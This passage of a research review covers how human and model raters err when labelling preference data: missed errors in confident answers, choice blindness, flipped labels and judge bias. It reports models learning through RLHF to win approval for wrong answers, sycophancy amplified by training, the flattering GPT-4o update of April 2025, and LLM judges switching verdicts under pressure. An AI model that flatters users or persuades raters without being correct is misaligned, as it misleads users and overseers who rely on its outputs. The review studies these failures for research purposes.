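The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the experts found the most. Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught at most about 9% of the errors in assertive answers (2.2 out of 24.6), compared with at most 21% in answers with no tone instruction and at most 57% in cautious ones. The pattern was similar for answers that misrepresented the request, such as a summary that changed the facts of an article.

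The expert figures are imprecise because they come from few answers. The percentages correspond to 14 errors in 57 assertive answers and 6 in 48 cautious ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap between experts and crowdworkers was 17 points wider for assertive answers than for cautious ones, about 2.2 standard errors. It was only 6 points wider for assertive answers than for answers with no tone instruction, which could easily be due to chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a cautious tone helps people notice errors than that extra assertiveness hides them.

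The instructions also changed what the answers contained. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model with the cautious instruction said it didn't know much about it and described ordinary gin instead. With the assertive instruction, it gave a recipe. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The crowdworkers were therefore checking answers that differed in their errors as well as their tone, and some of the difference may come from how hard each error was to check.

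Answers that people rated as more assertive also received higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't prove that assertiveness raised the scores, because good answers may also sound more assertive. But factual errors seemed to matter surprisingly little. In an earlier experiment with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues found that factual errors lowered the quality score much less than refusing a reasonable request, which lowered it most.

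### More approval without more correct answers

If raters reward answers that sound right, a model trained on their ratings might become more convincing without becoming more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two small language models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

One model answered questions about long passages. It chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and 35 raters had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. The other model wrote programs to solve coding problems. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and they could run it and write their own tests. For each task, raters judged outputs for 250 questions without knowing whether each output came from before or after training.

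The researchers trained the reading model separately with two reward models. One had learned from people judging arguments on this kind of task, and the other from general preferences on Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, which was meant to imitate how students check code.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' mistakes, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
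|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three setups. After training, raters approved about 14 more out of every 100 programs and also misjudged about 14 more, so nearly all of the extra approvals must have gone to incorrect programs.

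Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setup, made more mistakes after training, so a few gullible raters don't account for the result. The researchers had already dismissed raters on the reading task who blindly agreed with the model during practice.

But the training had serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected the code and found that the reading model received only the beginning of each passage during training. For 86% to 88% of the questions, that part did not contain enough information to answer them. The reward models received none of the passage, so they could only judge whether an argument sounded plausible. In programming, the length limit truncated roughly a third of the problems.

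Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward, a newer language model and full passages for both the model and its reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%, the rate expected from guessing. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. This suggests that much of the original result arose because the model had no way to learn the right answers.

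They did not repeat the human ratings, which remain useful. After training, raters approved about two-thirds of the model's wrong arguments, whatever caused it to write them. The experiment is good evidence that people can miss errors in persuasive answers, but weak evidence about how often ordinary training produces such answers.

### Does time pressure explain the mistakes?

The reading passages averaged roughly 3,700 words (about 5,000 tokens). At 250 words a minute, one passage would take about 15 minutes to read, but raters had only three. They must have skimmed it or relied heavily on the model's argument. The dataset's official answers came from people with no time limit, so careful readers can answer these questions.

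Raters had the same time limits for outputs from before and after training, so the limits alone cannot explain why they did worse on the later ones. They didn't put in less effort either. They used the full three minutes on the reading task in both cases, and spent slightly longer on programs from after training (558 seconds, compared with 540). But a short time limit may make a persuasive argument effective, because the rater has no time to check it.

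The payment scheme also encouraged guessing. On the programming task, raters earned $2 for saying they were unsure. If they leaned one way with 75% confidence, they earned $4 for being right and $2 for being wrong, so saying they were unsure never paid more. Some approvals of wrong programs were probably guesses, which a convincing output could easily tip towards approval.

Hosking and colleagues set no such limit, but their crowdworkers had reasons to hurry too. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers they checked and typically more than £13 an hour, which implies they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair. In that time they had to read the request and both answers, then check each answer for seven kinds of error.

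To measure the effect of time pressure, researchers could randomly assign raters either three or twenty minutes to judge the same outputs. If the rise in approved wrong answers disappeared with more time, slower rating would be a remedy. Developers would still have to pay for the extra time, because raters on ordinary preference tasks often work quickly too.

### How training amplifies a small bias

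A slight bias in the labels can have a much larger effect on the trained model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens for sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. The same mathematics applies to other traits, such as a confident tone.

Consider all the answers a model might give to one prompt before training. Some agree with the user's mistake and others correct it. Light training makes agreement more common if the agreeing answers have a higher average reward than the correcting ones. In statistical terms, agreement and reward must have a positive covariance, meaning that they tend to rise together. The size of the change is approximately

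change in agreement ≈ p × (1 − p) × gap / λ

where p is the share of answers that agree before training, and the gap is the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting. As before, λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

Suppose a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the model initially agrees 20% of the time. Raters prefer the agreeing answer to a correction 62% of the time, which gives it a score 0.5 higher in the Bradley–Terry model. With λ at 1, the formula predicts that agreement will rise by 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 8 percentage points. The exact calculation multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.5), or 1.65, which raises agreement from 20% to 29%. With a weaker penalty, λ = 0.25, the odds rise more than sevenfold and agreement reaches 65%.

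The starting rate matters because this kind of training can only make answers the model already gives more or less common. If the model never agrees that Sydney is the capital, p is zero and a biased reward has no agreeing answers to reinforce. With the same raters, a model that is sure of a fact is therefore less likely to learn to agree with a false claim about it than a model that wavers.

Even if raters choose agreement more than half the time, training on their choices won't necessarily increase it. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are polite and plausible and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is absurd and wins only 1% of the time. Raters then favour agreement in 54% of comparisons. But the absurd answers get such low rewards that the average reward for agreeing is slightly lower than for correcting, so very light training would reduce agreement.

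Stronger training would have the opposite effect. With λ at 1, the absurd answers almost disappear while the plausible ones become more common, and agreement rises from 20% to about 25%. A developer who checked only the average reward would miss this, because the condition for stronger training compares averages of exp(reward/λ), which give more weight to the highest-scoring answers.

Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's previous reply. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. The supportive answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, the rewards would push a model towards agreement.

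The direction of the gap also predicted the effect when the researchers generated several answers and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased agreement with the user on prompts where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the others. This supports the account of how a biased reward changes behaviour, but it doesn't show that biased raters caused the bias in these reward models, because a reward model may also favour a false answer if it hasn't learned the relevant fact.

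Raters might favour agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes are common, this preference should be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but have not tested it. Feedback buttons in public chatbots work this way, with users rating answers to their own prompts.

### Flattery and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

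*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how much people like being told they are right. In one experiment, 804 participants each imagined being in a personal dispute taken from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read an AI answer that either supported the poster's actions or agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either flattered them or did not.

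Participants rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality in both experiments. They trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make amends.

The experiment with imagined disputes is closer to paid rating, because developers often ask raters to imagine that they are the user. The quality advantage was about the same size in both experiments, which suggests that flattery can raise a score even when it isn't about the rater's own life. But people may have sincerely liked the supportive answers, even though the answers made them less inclined to apologise, so these ratings are less clearly mistakes than approving a wrong program is.

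OpenAI had a similar problem when it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

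A few days later, OpenAI explained more fully in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the combined changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. It had no specific test for sycophancy, and its broader evaluations looked good. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users.

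Those results were a poor check on the training because they partly relied on the same kind of feedback. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well in a trial that counts them, even if its advice has not improved. Testers who were looking for other qualities noticed something that the ratings had not shown.

OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It published no comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the new signal. The episode does show that users' immediate approval can be misleading enough to matter, since OpenAI withdrew the model within days even though trial users had liked it.

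### When it makes sense to trust confidence

Trusting a confident answer can be reasonable. People often sound more certain when they know more, and the same could be true of a chatbot. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. It sounds confident in 56 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones. A confident answer is then right 90% of the time (56 out of 62), compared with 37% for a cautious one (14 out of 38). A rater with no time to check would be sensible to choose the confident answer.

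Favoring confident answers helps raters judge the original model, but this stops working if the developer rewards confidence directly. Training could teach the model to sound confident in all 100 answers without getting any more of them right. A confident answer would then be right only 70% of the time, and users would lose a useful warning about the 30 wrong ones, so the new model would be harder to judge.

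The link between confidence and accuracy may already be weak. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) argues that the confidence models report reflects their commitment to an answer more than whether it is right. Reported confidence differs from a confident writing style, but this argument is still a reason not to assume that a model sounds sure because it knows the answer. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, the confident tone came from an instruction, so it gave raters no reason to expect fewer errors.

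Developers can't necessarily rely on raters to know when a task is beyond their ability. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people judged comments with and without logical fallacies, and were about equally confident in both cases. They may still have noticed the fallacies, because someone can be as sure that one argument is bad as that another is good, and their ratings of logical accuracy were more sensitive to fallacies than their confidence was. But the result suggests that a developer could not find the flawed comments by looking for hesitant raters.

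How comfortable people are with an answer may also depend little on its quality. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) compared experts' and ordinary people's ratings of chatbot advice about abuse involving technology, such as stalking through a phone. The ordinary participants rated how confident they felt about the answers and how difficult the advice would be to follow. Their ratings did not differ significantly between answers that experts considered perfect and imperfect. The participants agreed little with one another, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

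Some raters may simply prefer confident prose. Hedges take time to read, and a user who wants a recipe may find repeated warnings irritating. If two answers are equally accurate and a rater likes the more direct one, the label records a real preference. But a rater who missed an error in the more direct answer would also choose it, and the developer can't tell from the label which happened.

### Separating a taste for confidence from a missed error

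The most useful comparison keeps the facts the same and changes only the tone. A researcher would write a correct answer and one containing a factual error, each in a confident and a hedged version. Each rater would see one of the four versions and mark any statement they thought was false.

If 60% of raters catch the error in the hedged version and 40% catch it in the confident version, the confident tone caused about 20% of raters to miss it. A taste for confident prose cannot explain this difference, because the raters were looking for errors, not choosing a favourite. With 100 raters per version, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points, so a 20-point difference would be unlikely to arise by chance.

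The correct versions are needed because hedging might make raters suspicious of everything. If they also mark more true statements as false in the hedged version, general suspicion may explain some of the extra errors they catch. Asking them to mark the exact statement they think is wrong helps separate careful checking from a vague sense that something is off.

To measure taste, the researcher would show other raters the two correct versions side by side and tell them an expert had checked both. If 60% still chose the confident version, it would probably be because they liked its style. Without the expert's assurance, some might choose it because they thought it was more likely to be right.

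The researcher could then pair a confident answer that contains the error with a hedged answer that is correct. Suppose 50 of 100 raters choose the confident one. The researcher points out the error and asks everyone to choose again, and 15 of those 50 keep their choice. These 15 seem to prefer the confident answer despite its error, while the other 35 probably chose it because they missed the error or underestimated its importance. Some people change their answers whenever they see a question again, so a comparison group should choose twice without learning about the error.

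The result affects what a developer should do. If raters are missing errors, more time, better sources or expert checking could improve the labels. If they simply like confident prose, those measures won't change their choices, and statistically adjusting the reward for style could remove something users value.

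## Raters who do not notice that their choice was swapped

Psychologists use the term "choice blindness" for a person's failure to notice that the option they just picked has been swapped for the one they rejected. If raters often miss such swaps, their preferences may be less settled than developers assume, because people can easily lose track of a preference they formed only when asked.

### Photographs that people had rejected

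Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked why they had chosen it. Three times per person, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

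People objected at once to 46 of 354 swaps, or 13%. Including every later sign that someone had noticed, the figure was at most 26%. People noticed somewhat more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but no more often when the two faces looked very different. They explained swapped choices in as much detail and as confidently as real ones. Some explanations described features that only the substitute had. Others fitted only the original choice. For example, one person holding a photograph of a solemn woman said they had picked her because she smiled.

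The effect also appears with opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a trick paper survey to reverse two of each person's answers to moral questions. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued for the opposite of what they had just said.

A participant who says nothing about a swap may still have noticed it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran two computer versions of the experiment with 64 people. They later explained the trick and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs. With colour photographs, participants identified 83% of the swaps they had not reported. With black-and-white faces, which are harder to remember, they identified 29%. Participants' pupils also widened when a swapped picture appeared, even if they said nothing about it.

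Ten people in the colour experiment never objected, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the study. Some participants may have realised only afterwards that there had been swaps, so 83% could be too high. Even so, the experiments suggest that many people in such studies notice the swap and go along with it.

### Swapping chatbot answers

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) applied the test to preference labels. Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of short chatbot answers from Anthropic's public preference dataset. After ten of the choices, participants saw a new page with one answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to justify the choice in writing. On four of these ten pages, the answer was the one the participant had rejected. The page did not include the other answer or indicate whether the displayed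 one had been A or B.

Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, leaving 91% undetected. The published 95% interval of 86.2% to 94.2% treats the trials as independent, but all 18 objections came from only 11 people. Accounting for repeat objections by the same person widens the margin of error from about four points to five or six, but the share of undetected swaps is still very high.

Wu used language models to sort the justifications by which answer they described, and then checked the results by hand:

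| What the participant wrote | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Said that the displayed answer was not the one they chose | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fit the answer they originally chose | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the swapped answer | 21% |
| Wrote something too vague to fit either, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |

The clearest example of the third kind comes from the question of why Lucifer is called the "morning star". One participant chose an answer saying that the name may have come from the planet Venus. The next page instead showed an answer claiming that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised this answer as specific and accurate, and repeated the claim about its brightness.

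### What an unnoticed swap measures

The website recorded each click before it swapped the answers, so the stored labels still matched what participants had chosen, and the 91% is not a rate of false labels. Wu argues that people who notice a swap but stay silent produce the same corrupted training signal as people who don't notice. That would be true only if the developer stored the swapped answer as the choice, which does not happen in ordinary labelling.

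The study measures both how firmly people hold on to a choice and how readily they defer to what the page shows as their choice. Deference probably explains a good part of the result. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. More than a third of the justifications fit the original answer, so those participants apparently remembered what they had liked about it. The scoring was also strict, because participants who only called the displayed answer poor were counted as not having noticed the swap.

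The materials made the swaps hard to catch. Two answers could enter the study if they differed by just over a tenth of their characters. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, barely better than chance, which suggests that many pairs were close or that participants were not trying very hard. A useful control would swap in an obviously worse answer, such as one in the wrong language. If participants missed that swap too, the closeness of the pairs would not explain why.

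Researchers could test whether a swap changes preferences by showing raters both answers again later and asking them to choose again. If raters repeated their original choice 77% of the time without a swap and 60% of the time after one, the swap would have changed the choice in 17% of cases. Wu cites a 2014 experiment in which swapped choices between faces carried over into later choices, but nobody has reported this for chatbot answers.

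Some developers ask raters to explain their choices, partly to check that they are paying attention. But the "morning star" participant wrote a specific explanation for a choice they had not made, so a good explanation is weak evidence that the label records a preference. Developers also can't count on raters to report a display error. Similar mistakes happen in data processing. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that went unnoticed for months. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

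### Training reward models on flipped labels

Wu's second experiment measured how false labels in the training data would affect reward models. It used the same Anthropic dataset, with 160,800 pairs for training. Wu flipped the labels on a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of these pairs, then trained two reward models at each level, one based on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and the other on Gemma 2 (2 billion). The 8,552 test pairs kept their original labels.

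The main measure was the average score gap between the chosen and rejected answers in the test pairs. According to fitted curves, this gap halved when 16.3% of labels were flipped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen answer scores higher, fell much more slowly. DeBERTa's accuracy started at about 67% and dropped by 0.9 points with 10% of labels flipped and by 4.5 points with 30%.

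The Bradley–Terry formula explains most of this difference, because random flips pull the recorded shares towards 50%. Suppose 95% of raters prefer A, which gives a score gap of 2.9. If 16% of labels are flipped, the recorded share falls to about 81% and the gap to 1.4. If only 73% prefer A, the same flip rate reduces the gap from 1 to 0.65. A still scores higher in both cases, so in theory accuracy would not change, since it does not depend on the size of the gap. In practice, accuracy falls somewhat because the model learns from limited data and gets some close pairs wrong.

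The formula also predicts that flipping 25% of labels will at least halve any gap. Gemma's gap did not halve until 32.6% were flipped, so it shrank less than it would have if the model's scores had followed the recorded choices exactly. Both models are small, and larger reward models may respond differently.

Accuracy can also stay steady while many individual predictions change. With 10% of labels flipped, DeBERTa picked a different winner from the clean model in 11.3% of test pairs. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6.1% of the pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right:

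| Labels flipped | Predictions that changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 6% | 5% |
| 30% | 20% | 12% | 8% |
| 50% | 44% | 31% | 13% |

Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because two models trained on the same clean labels from different random starting points also disagree on some pairs.

Flipping labels also raised the correlation between an answer's length and DeBERTa's score, from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped. Length may be easier than quality to learn from noisy labels. If so, symmetric errors by raters can bias the trained model towards one kind of answer, even though the raters had no such bias.

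*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found a somewhat faster loss of accuracy. A reward model trained on clean labels scored 84.3% on RewardBench, a public test for reward models. Replacing a quarter of the labels with arbitrary ones reduced the score to 80.4%, and replacing half reduced it to 75.7%. Arbitrary labels are sometimes right by chance, so replacing labels this way does less damage than flipping the same share.

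### When a smaller score gap matters

A smaller reward gap isn't always harmful, because a developer can offset a halved gap by halving λ, the weight on the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. Many developers rescale rewards before training anyway. But rescaling cannot restore a correct order that the reward model has lost, and it doesn't fully undo the effect of the flips, because they shrink large gaps by a greater proportion than small ones.

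Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training extremely slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the language model is likely to produce. A less accurate reward model that separates those answers more clearly can work better. Their experiments rescaled the rewards first, so the result concerns how well a model distinguishes likely answers, not just how large its scores are. A developer should check the spread of scores on the language model's own answers as well as accuracy on a benchmark.

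Wu tested the practical effect by using the damaged reward models for best-of-N selection. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model selected the answer it scored highest among the first one, two, four and so on up to 64, and the clean reward model then scored the selected answers. Selecting with the clean model improved the score by 0.335. The improvement shrank as more labels were flipped and disappeared at 50%.

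Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so the decline must come from changes in that order, not from smaller gaps between scores. The comparison also favours the clean model, because its own scores were used to grade the answers it selected. No person judged whether the selected answers were worse.

Wu also emphasises that every damaged model gave its picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew, which creates an illusion of progress. Scores rise this way with any scoring method, since the highest of 64 random numbers will usually exceed the highest of four. This is still a good reason for developers not to treat a rising reward as evidence of better answers.

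### Flips on close pairs

Raters probably waver most when two answers are close, so Wu also flipped labels selectively. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models. It changed 40% of DeBERTa's predictions, almost as many as flipping half of all labels at random. Flipping the 30% with the largest gaps changed 23% of DeBERTa's predictions and left most of the signal intact.

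This result is surprising because flips on clear pairs should do more harm. If raters favour A by 52 to 48, reversing every label moves the score gap from 0.08 to −0.08. Reversing a preference of 95 to 5 moves it from 2.9 to −2.9. Perhaps the pairs with small gaps differed in ways that were easy for people to see but hard for the model to learn, while other pairs in the data contained the same information as the clear ones. An experiment using pairs that people themselves rated as close would show whether wavering raters do this much damage.

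Developers can detect random flips if they have labels they trust. When Wu compared against a model trained on clean labels, a standard statistical test detected the flips in 64% of trials with 10% of labels flipped, and in every trial with 20% flipped. Most developers have no clean version of their data, but they could pay for careful labels on a subset and train a comparison model on those.

### Telling a model that it chose the other answer

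Some developers use a language model instead of human raters to judge which answer is better. Wu gave a version of the swap test to fifteen such model judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each model compared 200 pairs and explained its choices. The experimenter then replied as if the model had chosen the other answer and asked what made that one stronger.

Nine models almost always corrected the false claim, accepting it in at most 1.5% of cases, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%. The models did much better than the human raters, but their test was easier because both answers and their own earlier explanation were still in the context. When the earlier reply gave the choice without an explanation, four models accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

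Open disagreement had a much larger effect. In another condition, the experimenter correctly stated the model's choice, said the other answer was much better and suggested that the model reconsider. Among the thirteen models with usable results, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. Switching can be reasonable on a matter of taste, since the objection is evidence of what a person likes. But if a judge nearly always switches when someone disagrees, its verdict adds little to that person's opinion. Developers should keep any hint of the expected verdict out of the prompt, including which answer came from their newest model.

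### Do model judges lean towards "yes" or "no"?

Model judges might also inherit the human tendency to agree. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun asked five models about legal texts in English, German and Polish. The neutral version of a question offered two options, such as "valid" and "void". In other versions, Braun asked whether the model agreed, or disagreed, that the clause was valid.

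In English, the models answered "no" to the plain yes/no question more often than they picked the equivalent option in the neutral version. For GPT-4o, the count rose from 1,265 to 2,145 out of 3,394. Braun concluded that models lean towards "no" in English whichever way the question is framed, whereas people lean towards "yes". German and Polish showed no consistent pattern.

The published English counts also allow the reversal test that Hill and Roberts used on survey statements. A model accepts the claim if it answers "yes" to "do you agree?" or "no" to "do you disagree?", and a positive gap between the two rates indicates a lean towards "yes":

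| Model | Accepts the claim when asked if it agrees | Accepts the claim when asked if it disagrees | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1% | 41.0% | +26.2 points |
| Mistral Small 24B | 41.7% | 21.6% | +20.1 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.3% | 47.3% | +28.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.0% | 7.9% | +30.1 points |
| GPT-4o | 41.8% | 43.5% | −1.7 points |

On this measure, four of the five models leaned towards "yes" and GPT-4o hardly leaned at all. Braun reached a different conclusion by comparing the number of "no" answers to "do you disagree?" with the number of times the model rejected the claim in the neutral version. But answering "no" to that question means accepting the claim. All five models did reject the claim more often in both the "agree" and "disagree" versions than in the neutral one. Some of the gap may also come from models misreading the double negative.

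Newer models differ in whether they lean towards "yes" or "no". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on thousands of yes/no questions about what follows from words like "probably" and "might". Claude Opus 4.7 leaned towards "no". It was right on 57% of the questions whose answer was "yes" and 82% of those whose answer was "no". Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned slightly towards "yes", and one very small model said "yes" to almost everything. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, and models may do better with it on.

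Model judges often approve too readily when asked whether a piece of work is good. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to check feedback that language models had written on students' faulty Python programs. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones.

Overall accuracy hides this failure because only about 7.5% of comments were invalid. Out of 1,000 comments, a judge with those rates would accept 888 of the 925 valid ones and reject 19 of the 75 invalid ones. It would be right 91% of the time but miss three-quarters of the invalid comments. Newer models still have this problem. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), GPT-5.4 had a false positive rate of 43% when judging suggested improvements to websites. Instructing it to be more conservative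 raised its kappa with human raters from 0.40 to 0.48, still well below the 0.72 between experts.

### Replacing human raters with models

Model judges do not get tired, and they rarely change their verdicts. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) cites large evaluations in which they repeated their earlier verdicts more than 95% of the time but were still systematically biased. The repeat test is therefore even less informative for models than for people, because it detects only inconsistency.

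Using several models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 human labels per item. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about as much as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong on 9% of items. Ten human labels were worth between four and six independent ones, depending on the dataset. That comparison favours people, because the human majority defined the right answers. But the models also made correlated errors on RewardBench, which has set answers. Nine judges were worth about two there, and the best single model was right more often than the panel (95.5%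 compared with 92.7%).

A majority vote also cannot correct a bias that most judges share. In Jain and colleagues' study, a majority vote among the 14 judge models caught only 19% of invalid comments. Rejecting a comment whenever at least four judges objected raised this to 31%. To better estimate how often each feedback-writing model was right, the researchers used human labels to measure each judge's error rates and corrected for them, which reduced the largest error to 1.2 points. The correction assumes that a judge is equally lenient towards every model it assesses, so developers should recheck it with fresh human labels when they assess a new kind of model.

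Models can come close to human raters when the criteria are clear. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and a model judge decided whether chatbot answers broke specific written rules. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.71 between the judge and the people and 0.76 among the people. The test covered only 90 answers, but it suggests that models can take over some well-defined checks.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examined three benchmarks for model judges and found that human raters reached only partial consensus on 29% to 60% of items, and little consensus on another 3% to 50%. A model judge can score well overall by matching people on the easy items. Before replacing raters with a model judge, a developer should measure its agreement with people separately on the items where people disagree, and have several people label each of those items so that the comparison does not depend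 on one person's choice.

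## Repeated ratings in the PRISM and PluriHarms datasets

Most public preference datasets can't show whether raters would repeat their judgements, because a rater seldom judges the same item twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found two partial exceptions, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which the same person sometimes scored identical or similar items on a 100-point scale. They argue that many of these scores contradict each other, that some reflect no preference, and that the least consistent raters make harm judgements more lenient. Some of their examples are striking, but several of their main figures don't measure inconsistency.

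### Two datasets built for other purposes

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records how 1,500 people around the world rated 21 language models in late 2023. Participants chose what to talk about, although the researchers asked for some conversations about personal values and some about controversial subjects. Up to four models answered a person's opening message, and the person rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The website saved the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100 but did not show the number. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two answers at each turn. The dataset contains 68,371 scored answers from 8,011 conversations.

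Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a slider takes more mental effort than a plain choice and adds noise to each person's scores. Someone whose opinion hasn't changed may therefore give the same answer two different scores.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 Americans each read the same 150 requests to a chatbot, in random order, and score how harmful a helpful answer would be. A question about the weather in Seattle marked 0 on the scale, and a request for help with child trafficking marked 100. The researchers chose many borderline requests because they wanted to study disagreement.

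Nobody scored the same PluriHarms request twice, but some requests were close variants. A language model had written 11 versions, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, of each of 5,692 starting requests, and the final 150 could include two versions of the same starting request. The variants are poorly suited to testing consistency because the model wrote them to differ in harm.

### Counting inconsistent pairs

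Ghafouri and colleagues found similar items using software that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Comparing two lists gives a similarity score, which is 1 for identical texts. They required a score of at least 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, which has no exact repeats. They called a pair inconsistent if one person's ratings of the two items differed by 15 points or more.

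The researchers chose 15 points because it is about one standard deviation of the differences, which they regard as more than ordinary noise. But if the differences are normally distributed around zero, almost a third of them will exceed one standard deviation, so the rule will also flag many differences that are just ordinary noise.

By this rule, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of requests, each scored by 90 to 100 people. In four of the seven, Ghafouri and colleagues judged one request more harmful than the other. In one of these four, the first request was for a description of children tormenting a stray cat, and the second was for graphic detail of abuse over several days.

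A careful rater should score the graphic version higher. About 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs were cases like this, in which the rater scored the worse request more than 15 points higher. The researchers classified these pairs as consistent in their follow-up analysis, so 35.7% is far too high an estimate of inconsistency.

The other three pairs are a better test, because the researchers considered the two requests equivalent:

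| Subject of the two requests | Average score, wording A | Average score, wording B | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

Across the three, 47 of 281 pairs of scores (16.7%) differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, a rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by changing boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

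The average scores for the two reactor requests differed by 15 points. Random slips alone should have left the averages similar, so the wording affected raters as a group. Ignoring alarms may sound more reckless than raising power, or raters may have seen a real difference that the researchers did not. The security requests are better evidence that individuals wavered, since their averages were almost equal but more than a fifth of raters gave the two requests scores over 30 points apart. Still, some of these raters may have had firm but opposite views about which request was more suspicious.

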